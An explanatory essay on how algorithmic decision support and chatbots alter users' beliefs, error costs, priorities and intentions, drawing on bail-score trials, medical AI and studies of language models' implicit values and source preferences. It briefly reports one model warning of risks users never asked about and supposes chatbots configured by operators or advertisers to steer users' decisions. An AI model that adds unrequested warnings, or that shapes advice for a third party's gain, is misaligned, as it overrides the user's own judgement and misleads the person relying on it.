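# How AI decision-support systems shape the intentions and judgement of the people who use them

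## What is AI decision support, and what can it change in a decision?

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a choice that a person formally makes. A judge uses one when she sets bail with a defendant's risk category in front of her, and so does a loan officer whose screen shows an applicant's chance of default. The person has the final say, whereas in full automation a rule fixes the outcome and nobody considers the individual case. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people have also used chatbots, which are much less specialized, to help them make decisions. Chatbots run on language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and respond in text.

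A person can have the final say without the decision being entirely their own. A loan officer may change her decision because a forecast has corrected a bad guess, which is what her bank bought the software for. She may also change it because she would find it awkward to explain going against a recommendation, even if her estimate of the applicant's risk has not changed.

### Predictions, recommendations and conversations

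Courts in the United States have used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since at least the 1970s, and Kentucky's system shows the difference between a prediction and a recommendation. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reproduces the points system that took effect in Kentucky in March 2011. Twelve questions about the defendant carried points, including seven for a new charge while another case was pending and one for lacking a verified means of support. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The judge saw the category but not the score.

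A rating of this kind only predicts how likely a released defendant is to miss court or commit a crime. The judge still has to decide what to do about that risk. Two judges can accept the same rating and make different decisions if one worries more about releasing someone who then commits a crime and the other worries more about jailing someone who would have turned up for trial.

In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature added a recommendation to the risk assessment, proposing that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants. Recommending release without bail for someone rated "moderate risk" requires a decision about how much risk is worth running to keep a person out of jail, and the legislators had now made that trade-off before any case reached a judge. Alex Albright, the economist whose research McKay reports, found that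 bail decisions changed after the law, although the assessment's questions and points had stayed the same.

Albright places such arrangements on a scale that runs from people deciding without algorithmic information to a rule dictating the outcome. In between, people receive either predictions alone or predictions with recommendations. Both of these are common outside the courts. A lender's model may estimate the risk of default, and the firm may then advise its staff to refuse applicants whose risk exceeds a cut-off. In mental health care, professionals can consult a predicted risk of self-harm when they decide whether to admit a patient to hospital.

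A conversation with a language model is hard to place on this scale because the user writes the question. The user also chooses which facts to include, often gives only one side of a quarrel, and can argue with the reply. The reply may combine a forecast and a recommendation in the same sentence, whereas a judge in Kentucky could tell the risk category from the legislature's advice. It may also give reasons for both and include a draft of the email that would carry out the decision.

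Many people now have such conversations. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and that 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. Not all of those tasks are decisions. The closest figure for decisions comes from a vendor, Microsoft, whose *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) classed 49% of more than 100,000 chats with its Copilot assistant as "cognitive work", a broad category that includes analysing information, solving problems and evaluating options.

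Estimates of how many people use AI for personal advice depend heavily on the survey question. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of US adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. About one US adult in seven (53% of that group) turned to it for advice on difficult situations with other people.

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, drew a random sample of a million chats, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used an automated classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 6% of the remaining chats fit this description, including some in which people asked whether to take a job or move halfway across the world. Of these, 26% were about careers and 12% about relationships.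 Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead.

### Four things a system can change

Suppose Ruth has an offer of a better-paid job in a city five hours away. Her partner cannot move for two years. She thinks the relationship has a 40% chance of lasting if she goes, and she would gladly take the job if she were confident that it would last. She explains this to a chatbot.

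The most familiar way for the chatbot to influence her decision is by changing her beliefs. It might give her figures on how other couples fared, or point out that the contract allows her to work from home on Fridays, and she might raise her estimate that the relationship would survive the distance from 40% to 60%. Whether this changes what she does depends on her decision threshold, the probability at which the better choice switches from staying to going. She could go and lose the relationship, or stay and give up the job when the relationship would have survived. If she considers these mistakes equally bad, her threshold is 50%, so she stays at 40% and goes at 60%.

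Ruth's decision can also change while her belief stays at 40%, if her error costs change, meaning how bad she judges each mistake to be relative to the other. She dreads a failed move partly because she would have only herself to blame. If she could say she had only followed sensible advice, she might judge that mistake half as bad as the opposite one. Her threshold would then fall from a half to a third, because a two-in-three risk of the lesser mistake balances a one-in-three risk of one twice as bad. Since 40% is more than a third, she would go, even though she had learned nothing new about her relationship. Albright explains the Kentucky judges' behaviour in much the same way: once the legislature had recommended release, it could take some of the blame for a release that went wrong.

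A conversation can also alter Ruth's value priorities, the relative importance she gives to competing values in this particular judgement. The chatbot's replies might keep returning to ambition, or include a question about what she would regret at seventy, and lead her to care more about independence and less about living near someone she loves. A good friend might have asked her the same question, and she might be grateful for it. This shift will usually alter her error costs too, since losing a partner is a smaller loss to somebody who gives closeness less weight. An observer who sees only that she took the job therefore cannot tell whether her priorities changed or the advice merely relieved her of blame. The observer would have to ask her how sad the end of the relationship would be. She would think it less sad than before if her priorities had changed, but just as sad, and less her responsibility,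 if she had only been relieved of blame.

Beliefs, priorities and the seriousness of possible errors all feed into deliberation, which an intention brings to a close. The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in over time. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains it, a person can want something more than anything else without intending it. To intend it, she must be committed to it, which means she is disposed to keep the intention without reconsidering and to reason from it when she works out what to do next. Ruth may want the job more than anything else and still not have decided. Once she intends to take it, she stops asking whether to go and starts asking when to resign and where to live. She can still reopen the matter if, say, her partner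 falls ill, but until then she and other people can plan around her commitment.

Intentions have a separate entry because Bratman's work gives a reason to doubt that they simply follow from the other three. People can choose between options even when they see no grounds for ranking one above the other. If Ruth's reasons are evenly balanced, a reply that recommends the job could lead her to commit to it without changing her beliefs, her priorities or how bad each kind of error would be. People can also intend to do what they judge they shouldn't, as when a smoker concludes that he ought to quit but decides to carry on smoking.

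A system can also affect an existing intention. If Ruth had already decided to stay and asked the chatbot only for help requesting a raise from her current employer, a reply that made the case for leaving would reopen a question she had closed. A draft that worded her request as an ultimatum might, if she sent it, commit her to a course she never chose. Whether either counts as displacement, where an aim supplied by the system replaces the user's own, depends on whether she weighed and endorsed the change.

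Not all philosophers accept Bratman's account. Gilbert Harman and David Velleman, for instance, have argued that an intention is a kind of belief about what one is going to do, and on that view a change of intention is also a change of belief. The distinction still holds in practice, because Ruth's belief that she will take the job is separate from her estimate that the relationship will last, and advice could change either one alone.

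### Measuring the pull of advice

Psychologists have a standard experiment for measuring how far advice moves people, which they call the judge–adviser system. The "judge" is any participant who has to make an estimate, and has nothing to do with a court. She gives a number, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an adviser's estimate, which may come from one person, from several people or from an algorithm, and gives a final number of her own. Some experimenters pay participants for accuracy. The result is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

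weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If Ruth starts at 40, receives advice of 60 and ends at 48, she has moved 8 of a possible 20 points, so the weight is 8/20 = 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she averaged the two figures, and 1 that she adopted the advice completely. Researchers often treat averaging as the sensible benchmark when both parties are about equally well informed and made their estimates independently, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the right answer were 50, estimates of 40 and 60 would each be off by 10, but their average would be exact. People typically move less than halfway towards the advice.

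The measure is useful because it puts very different advisers on one scale. Experimenters can show two groups the same figure, tell one group that it came from a person and the other that it came from an algorithm, and compare how much weight each group gives it.

The formula has some technical gaps. If Ruth reacted against the advice and dropped to 35, her weight would be −0.25, but researchers usually record such cases as zero, which pushes the averages up somewhat. If her first estimate happened to match the advice, the formula would divide by zero and her weight would be undefined, even if the agreement had made her much more confident. The formula also needs numerical estimates, so it can't be applied directly to a choice between taking the job and staying.

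A larger difficulty is that the weight of advice measures how far people move toward the advice, but not whether the move was justified. A participant who goes from 40 to 48 after receiving advice of 60 has a weight of 0.4, whatever the correct answer is. If the answer is 58, the move cuts her error from 18 to 10, but if it is 42, the move triples her error from 2 to 6.

The weight also doesn't show whether the decision changed. Ruth's estimate rose eight points to 48%, which is still below her threshold of 50%, so she stays where she is. If her threshold had been 45%, the same rise would have led her to move to the new city. A recommendation that lowered her threshold to a third and left her estimate at 40% would also have changed her decision, but a researcher who measured only the estimate would have recorded a weight of zero.

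The data also leave out whose aims the advice served. The figure of 60 might come from a careful summary of research on couples who live apart, or from a chatbot that a recruitment firm has set up to fill vacancies. If Ruth moves to 48, either case is recorded as 0.4.

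## Whose probabilities and priorities does a recommendation contain?

Every recommendation, like Kentucky's advice on bail, combines an estimate of how likely something is with a judgement about which mistake would be worse. A doctor who sees only the words "scan recommended" can't tell how much each contributed. Her patient may well have the disease, or he may be unlikely to have it but the software's designers considered a missed case so serious that even a small chance justified a scan.

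### From a probability to an action

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) examines how recommendations can alter a user's own error costs. It models a choice between a safe action and a risky one. For a judge, jailing a defendant is safe and releasing him is risky. For a doctor, ordering a test is safe and skipping it is risky. The model assigns a cost of c_I to being cautious when nothing would have gone wrong, c_II to taking the risk when the outcome turns out to be bad, and zero to a correct decision.

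Let p be the probability of the bad outcome, in this case that the patient has the disease. Skipping the test is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost, meaning its average cost over many such patients, is p × c_II. Testing is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_I. The decision threshold, p*, is the probability at which the two are equal:

p* × c_II = (1 − p*) × c_I

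Solving for p* gives:

p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

The doctor does better to test only when the probability of cancer is above p*. This threshold depends only on the ratio between the harms of a missed cancer and a needless test, because doubling both leaves p* unchanged. Setting it therefore requires only a judgement of how many needless tests would be as bad as one missed cancer.

Suppose a clinic's software estimates that a patient has a 15% chance of a certain cancer, and the doctor must decide whether to send him for a scan. If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a needless scan, the threshold for scanning is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and the patient should have the scan. If a missed case is only 4 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and he should not have it.

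The doctor gets the same result by imagining 100 such patients. Scanning all of them would mean 85 needless scans. Scanning none would mean 15 missed cases, which are as bad as 135 needless scans at the first ratio but only 60 at the second.

The calculation also works in reverse. A threshold of p* implies that a missed case is (1 − p*)/p* times as bad as a needless test, so software that recommends a scan at a 5% risk of cancer weights a missed cancer 19 times as heavily as a needless scan. A cut-off of 50%, the default in many software packages, gives the two mistakes equal weight, whether or not the developer considered this.

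The derivation assumes that caution fully prevents the bad outcome, which is often untrue. A scan helps only if treatment does. If finding the cancer early averted only half the harm of a missed case, the ratio of 9 would in effect fall to 4.5 and the threshold would rise to 1/5.5, or about 18%. The patient at 15% would then go without a scan, even though neither his risk nor anyone's view of how bad a missed cancer is had changed.

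*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for risk scores in general. A risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, and users tend to read a high score as a reason to intervene. In bail decisions, some defendants would avoid a new arrest whatever the judge did, and others would be arrested again regardless. Cash bail prevents a new arrest only for a third group, who would be arrested if released without it but not if it were imposed, and it may cause a new arrest for some people. Two defendants with the same risk score can belong to different groups. A triage score would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each group, but the paper offers only a framework for such a score and does not build one.

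### Where the prior comes from

The 15% is also partly somebody's choice, because the same medical finding gives different probabilities with different priors. Suppose a blood test comes back abnormal in 60% of people with the cancer and 20% of people without it. An abnormal result is then three times as common in people with the cancer, so its likelihood ratio is 3 (60/20).

In a hospital clinic where 10% of patients have the cancer, 60 of the 100 ill patients in every 1,000 have an abnormal result, and 180 of the 900 healthy patients do too. A patient with an abnormal result therefore has a 60 in 240 chance of having the cancer, or 25%. In a family doctor's practice where 2% of patients have it, 12 of the 20 ill patients in every 1,000 have an abnormal result, and 196 of the 980 healthy patients do too. The chance there is 12 in 208, or about 6%.

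At a 10% threshold, the hospital patient should have a scan and the family doctor's patient should not. Both doctors have read the blood test correctly and consider a missed cancer equally bad. But if the family doctor's software uses a base rate from hospital patients and nobody has adjusted it, the software will recommend scanning patients whose real risk is about 6%.

Developers face a further difficulty when the outcomes in their data depend on earlier decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have committed a crime if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) calls this the selective labels problem. A developer who estimates the base rate from released defendants gets the rate for people whom past judges considered safe enough to release. If those judges noticed warning signs that never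 reached the file, such as a defendant's behaviour in court, the estimate will be too low for the people they held.

### What the system predicts

An accurate probability can still be the probability of the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, using past insurance claims and leaving out race.

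One algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But at the score above which patients automatically qualified, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. This was because their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they and the manufacturer changed the algorithm to predict a combination of health and costs, the disparity fell by 84%.

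Cost is a convenient outcome to predict because insurers already record it for everyone, while "health need" has no single measure. It was the wrong outcome for a hospital that wanted to help its sickest patients, though it might have been the right one for an insurer that wanted to forecast next year's bills. A doctor who saw only the score had no easy way to notice that it predicted cost rather than need.

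The cut-off in this programme was also a choice. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, so the software selected about 3% of patients however ill the group was overall. Such a cut-off usually reflects the number of places available. If the hospital doubled its budget, patients with lower scores would qualify, and the threshold would imply different weights for the errors, even though nobody had reconsidered how bad it is to leave a sick person without help.

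### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges shortly after an arrest, separates prediction from recommendation. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. The PSA's formula uses a defendant's age and criminal record to produce separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and committing a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. The formula is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction adds its own Decision Making Framework, a set of rules that turns the scores into a recommendation and takes account of local resources and the jurisdiction's tolerance for risk.

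Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, in what they believe was the first randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in real court decisions. According to an early draft of their paper, if a defendant scored 4 or less on both scales and had no violence flag, the recommendation was a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return, with no payment. If the higher of the two scores was 5, the recommendation was small cash bail, and if it was 6 or there was a violence flag, the recommendation was large cash bail. Raising the first cut-off from 4 to 5 would have changed every recommendation of small cash bail to release on a signature bond, without changing anybody's estimated risk.

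Court staff calculated PSA scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The first analysis covered 1,891 people, and the researchers stressed that the data were preliminary. Overall, the scores made little difference to the judge's decisions. The judge ordered a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the scores and in 705 of 948 cases with them. The scores may have made the judge slightly more lenient towards women and slightly stricter towards higher-risk men.

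The recommendations were harsher than the judge's own decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that, in the cases from the same trial where the judge didn't see the recommendations, the framework would have recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge set it for 25%.

Whether 36% is too many depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. Imai and colleagues gave one weight to a bad outcome, such as a new crime, and another to a needlessly harsh decision, then worked out the best decision for each defendant under many combinations of the two. A signature bond was best for the great majority, even among defendants for whom the framework recommended cash bail, unless the bad outcome was given much more weight than the needless harshness.

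Part of the explanation is that cash bail would have changed the outcome for few people. The researchers estimated that 67% of defendants would attend court without it and 20% would miss court whatever bail the judge set. That leaves 13% for whom bail of some amount would have made the difference.

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's unaided decisions with those of a hypothetical court that followed every recommendation. They calculated how the result depends on how bad one considers the outcome to be avoided, relative to a needless demand for cash bail. If that outcome is a violent crime, the judge did better as long as the crime is considered no more than about 2.9 times as bad as needless bail. For a missed court date, the judge was clearly better only if missing court is considered at most about 0.6 times as bad. Above those limits, the trial couldn't show that the judge was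 better.

Many people would say that a violent crime is far more than three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail, particularly since some defendants pay the bail and go home. For them, the trial doesn't show that the recommendations were too severe. Somebody who has seen a defendant spend a week in jail and lose his job because he couldn't raise $500 may put the ratio much lower. Each of them can use the trial to work out what follows from their ratio, but they have to choose the ratio on other grounds.

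In Utah, the PSA looked lenient compared with judges' own decisions. Imai and colleagues report on a similar randomised trial there, with 9,855 cases in four counties. Judges who did not see the PSA released 18% of defendants without cash bail, although the recommendations would have released 66%. Judges who saw it released 24%. The more heavily the researchers counted cash bail against a decision, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges made better decisions with the PSA than without it.

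The two places differed in procedure as well as in their local frameworks. Utah's judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, while the judge in Dane County could hear from lawyers about a defendant's job and family. Still, a defence lawyer might consistently have opposed the PSA in Wisconsin and welcomed it in Utah, because its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah.

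### McDougall's case for value-flexible medical AI

In medicine, the patient often bears the harm from both kinds of mistake, a needless scan and a missed cancer. This gives the patient a strong claim to decide how much worse one is than the other.

In *Computer knows best?*, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019) discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Her standard is shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient's values and goals help determine the treatment. She argues that recommending one treatment over another requires value judgements, such as how many months of life would justify severe side effects. If those judgements are fixed and hidden, a doctor may pass them on to patients who don't share them. Medicine would then risk returning to the paternalism of "doctor knows best", with a computer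 in the doctor's role.

McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" AI, which would respond to each patient's values and help doctors discuss them. She also considers this an opportunity, because including questions in the software about what matters to patients could prompt a conversation that busy doctors might otherwise skip.

In the scan example, two patients might each have a 15% risk of cancer. One watched his father die of that cancer and thinks a missed case is 9 times as bad as a needless scan. The other panics in scanners and would spend weeks dreading the result, so she thinks a missed case is only 4 times as bad. A value-flexible system would tell both that their risk is 15% but recommend a scan only to the first.

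The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had confused AI with machine learning, in which a system learns its rules from data. He also thought that she had overlooked how much machine learning could do to personalise medicine and had failed to separate evidence-based advice from the decision itself. McDougall (2019) replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that her argument was not "technoapocalyptic" and that systems like Watson created both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making.

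The complaint about terminology matters least here, because fixed priorities can enter through handwritten rules, such as Dane County's cut-offs, as easily as through a model that learned from data. The point about personalisation is partly right. More data about a patient can replace a rough estimate of 15% with a more accurate 8% or 30%, but they don't show how much she dreads a false alarm. A system could predict this from the choices of similar patients, but that prediction could be wrong too, and the doctor can ask her instead.

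Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decision is more convincing. Watson gave advice, and doctors and patients could still choose something else. How much this protects the patient depends on what the doctor sees. If the system shows her survival rates and side effects for each treatment, she and the patient can rank the options again by the patient's priorities. If it shows her only the ranking, they can reject it, but they can't tell which parts came from the evidence and which from somebody's view of what a patient should want.

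Value-flexible systems would have problems too, because people's values are hard to elicit. Few people arrive at a clinic knowing how many needless scans are as bad as a missed cancer, and their answer may depend on whether the question emphasizes the cancer or the false alarms. Imai and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for courts, where using their framework in practice would require someone to elicit these values carefully from decision-makers.

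The case for flexibility is also weaker in court than in medicine. Needless bail harms the defendant, while a crime harms a future victim, so neither can settle the ratio for both. If each judge entered a personal ratio, two defendants with the same record could receive different recommendations because they had different judges. A ratio that a legislature sets in public therefore has an advantage in court, even if some judges dislike it.

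### Who makes each choice

Several people usually contribute to a recommendation before the user sees it. Developers choose the outcome and the data, and purchasers often set the cut-offs, as Dane County did. A purchaser can also accidentally change the prior by using a system on patients or defendants unlike those in the developer's data.

Legislatures and regulators can decide which risks count. Imai and colleagues note that the laws of Arizona and Iowa directed judges to consider both new crimes and missed court dates, whereas New York's law focused on missed court dates. A prediction of new crimes could be equally accurate in all three states, but a recommendation that relied on it would fit the law only in Arizona and Iowa.

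| Choice | Who usually makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome to predict | Developer | Health costs in place of health need |
| Which population supplies the prior | Developer, or a purchaser who moves the system to a new setting | Hospital data behind advice to a family doctor |
| Where the cut-offs lie | Purchaser or legislature | Dane County's framework; Kentucky's 2011 law |
| Which risks may count | Legislature or regulator | New York's focus on missed court dates |
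| Whether to follow the recommendation | User | The judge in Dane County, who often set no bail where the framework recommended it |

People can revisit these choices after a system is in use. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes a method for using the Dane County data to design new scoring and recommendation rules that aim to increase overall expected utility, the average value of the results. But before using this method, somebody has to decide what each result is worth.

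A user can apply her own view of how bad each kind of error is only if she knows the probability. Judges who received the PSA saw the scores and the facts behind them as well as the recommendation, which is more than Kentucky's judges saw. But a 4 on a six-point scale is not a probability. A judge who thinks release is right below a 30% chance of a new crime needs to know how often people with a 4 go on to commit one. Without that figure, she can't tell whether her threshold matches the county's. With a chatbot, even the developer may be unable to say what relative weight a particular piece of advice gives to different errors, so researchers have to infer the chatbot's priorities from its answers.

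## What leanings does a language model bring to its advice?

A language model's advice favours some outcomes over others, but a user can't look up a threshold that shows how, as they could with Dane County's cut-offs. The model computes its reply from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and none of them is such a threshold. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks for career advice. Any useful reply has to give some weight to her income and some to her family's expectations, even if it mentions neither.

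Researchers could infer these priorities by describing the same patient to a chatbot repeatedly, raising the stated risk of cancer from 2% to 3% and so on, and noting the risk at which the advice switches from waiting to scanning. A switch at 8% would imply that a missed cancer counts 11.5 times as heavily as a needless scan (0.92/0.08). Most questions contain no probability to vary, so researchers instead look at which considerations a reply raises and which options it selects. For example, if someone complains about a job that doesn't match its description and the chatbot suggests ways to reshape the role, Huang and colleagues would record the value "personal agency".

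### Where the leanings come from

A model first learns to predict text, much of it from the web, and absorbs the reputations that people and organisations have there. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani et al., 2026) tested twelve models' preferences among news outlets, academic journals and online shops. Models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets in a similar order, perhaps because they had learned from much the same text. Repetition alone doesn't explain the order, however. In ten large collections of training text, Fox News appeared often with the phrase "journalistic standards" but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high.

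Developers then train the model further, often by asking people to compare answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they choose. If most raters prefer advice to save over advice to spend, the model will tend to recommend saving, even to people who already save too much. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, cite research in which raters from different cultures disagreed widely, and other work suggesting that standard training methods narrow the range of views a model expresses.

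This later training can change preferences considerably. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had trained one to follow instructions, and the other was trained on answers generated by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Their preferences among sources differed markedly.

Some developers also write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic has a "constitution" for Claude, which names warmth, caution and honesty among its core values, but a document like this leaves open how much of each a reply should contain. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compared three Claude models using about 310,000 conversations. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and often affirmed users' ideas, while Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and more often warned of risks users hadn't asked about. Somebody with a half-formed plan to quit her job might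 get encouragement from Sonnet 4.6 and a list of dangers from Opus 4.7. The differences were small on average, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean of all conversations, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not intend some of the variation.

The operator, the company that builds a product on a language model, adds standing instructions that users usually don't see. A shopping experiment by Khan and colleagues gives an idea of how much such instructions can do. They asked GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to choose between Amazon sellers of the same product. It picked the cheapest seller 48% of the time, and 70% of the time when instructed to focus on price. An instruction to focus on delivery time raised its choice of the fastest seller from 54% to 69%. These instructions served the shopper, but an operator could write others that served its own interests, as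 the recruitment firm with vacancies to fill might.

Advertising has recently become another possible source of leanings. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the adverts were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The adverts appear only on the Free and Go plans (Geo.tv, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries*, 2026). To choose them, a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). An advert can therefore match the decision a person is describing.

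Some of those decisions involve a lot of money. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) cites estimates that financial services' share of US advertising spending on ChatGPT grew from 2% in April to 13% in September. It also cites data showing that only about 43% of eligible US users were seeing adverts.

Spending figures can't show whether any advertiser has altered ChatGPT's advice, because a business can pay for an advert next to a reply without paying for the reply itself. Adverts and paid replies may become harder to tell apart. Geo.tv reports that in September OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as looking for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. If a bank sponsored an agent that answered questions about mortgages,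 the bank would have an interest in the answer as well as in the advert.

### Thirty everyday tasks

A model's priorities can show up in tasks that don't look like moral questions. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 such tasks to six models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, and to 100 people in the United States. Each model did each task 100 times. The tasks included choosing a flight, editing an email and working out a restaurant bill, and the instructions never mentioned the value the researchers wanted to observe.

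| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy fruit for $50 at a farmers' market instead of $45 at a chain store | 76% did | Claude always did; the other five did at most 5% of the time |
| Pay $15 instead of $12.50 for a battery from a shop that doesn't sell customers' data | 70% did | All six always did |
| Take the flight with the lowest emissions, at a higher price | 28% did | Claude and Llama 3 did about half the time; the others 0–17% |
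| Add a tip to a restaurant bill | 19.1% on average | From 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini) |
| Keep a quotation from the Quran when making an email more professional | 46% did | Gemini never did and Claude did 27% of the time; the other four always or almost always did |

On each of the 30 tasks, at least one of the six models gave answers that differed from people's by more than chance would explain, and on 21 tasks all six did. The models also differed from one another on 27 tasks. A newer version could differ from an older one in the same family. For example, Llama 2 added an average tip of 18.0%, while Llama 3 added 15.3%. Someone who relies on an assistant could therefore get different advice on the same question after an update.

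These results are hard to sum up as a general leaning towards thrift or generosity. Five of the models almost never paid the extra 11% for fruit from the farmers' market, yet they always paid the extra 20% for privacy. People paid both premiums most of the time.

The battery task also shows that a model can differ from people even when it gives their most common answer. Most participants chose the shop that protected privacy, but 30% preferred to save $2.50, and no model made that choice. Arunasalam and colleagues argue that matching the overall percentages wouldn't solve this. If 60% of people prefer the greener product, an assistant that recommends it 60% of the time will still give many of them the wrong recommendation. The assistant would have to find out what each user prefers, and the models they tested rarely asked.

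One task resembled a decision a teacher might bring to a chatbot. The researchers supplied ten pupils' test scores and asked for two study groups. People usually mixed strong and weak pupils, so the groups' average scores differed by only 6.2 points. GPT-4o did much the same. The other five models mostly put the strong pupils together, with average gaps of 17 to 28 points. Educators have long argued over whether to teach pupils in separate groups by ability, and a teacher who asked only for two groups might not notice that the reply reflected one side of that argument.

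The main data date from August and September 2024, and developers have since replaced all six models. Participants didn't spend real money, and some may have guessed that the researchers were interested in ethics and answered more ethically than they would when shopping. The study is therefore less useful for predicting what a current chatbot will recommend than for showing that ordinary tasks contain value judgements and that models make them differently.

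### Preferences for named sources

People also use chatbots to find and summarise information, so a model's leanings can affect a decision before the model gives any advice. Khan and colleagues tested the influence of a source's name separately from that of its content. They showed models pairs of news stories that meant the same thing, attributed them to different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards, varying the order of the stories. A model that responded only to the text should have favoured each outlet about half the time, but several models strongly and consistently favoured particular outlets.

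Some of these preferences were sensible. When recommending a paper, models chose one labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time in medicine but only 19% of the time in computer vision. Others were harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it appeared under its full name, but in 53% when it appeared as @apfactcheck, its X account.

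The researchers then tested the models on real news, using 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. They asked each model to pick one of three articles on each event. Most models favoured articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted noticeably, and the models chose articles written from a right-leaning perspective more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes increased the skew.

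An outlet's name can be good evidence. A reader who knows that one newspaper checks its facts and another invents them should trust the first more, even if today's articles look equally careful. A model's preference for certain outlets works like a prior, because it affects how much the model relies on an article before it processes the text. But the user may have a different prior and no chance to apply it. If a chatbot reads three articles and summarises one, she can't object to the choice because she never saw it being made.

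Most of the twelve models were small, and the larger ones had stronger preferences. The much bigger models behind today's main chatbots might have even stronger preferences, or they might be better at judging the text, so they are worth testing too.

### The cultural tilt

Researchers often audit a model's values by giving it survey questions that people in many countries have already answered and seeing whose answers it comes closest to. Rahman and colleagues, who review this work, report a consistent tendency for commercial models to match people in societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The pattern holds for several ways of classifying values, and it persists when researchers rephrase or translate the questions or tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person.

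Such a tilt could matter a good deal in personal advice. A young woman in a family that expects her to live near her parents might ask whether to take a job abroad. A reply that treats the choice as her own career decision isn't neutral between her values and those of a Western graduate, even if it lists the pros and cons fairly.

Results on the everyday tasks were more mixed. When Arunasalam and colleagues told models that a restaurant was in Japan, where many people consider tipping rude, the models lowered the tip only slightly. The human participants, who were all in the United States, also named more Asian Olympic swimmers than any of the models. But when asked to write about a successful country, the models chose an Asian one at least 57% of the time, compared with 47% for people. Three of the six models also preferred to write the day before the month, unlike most Americans. A leaning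 that appears in the average of many survey answers may be absent or reversed in a particular task.

A model's leanings can also vary with the user's language. After adjusting for the topic, the task and the values users had expressed, Anthropic found that Claude's replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people could therefore judge the same business plan differently if one asked about it in Hindi and was encouraged while the other asked in Russian and had her figures questioned. Anthropic doesn't know which features of its training data cause the difference, and hasn't decided how much of it is a fault, since speakers of different languages may expect different styles of advice.

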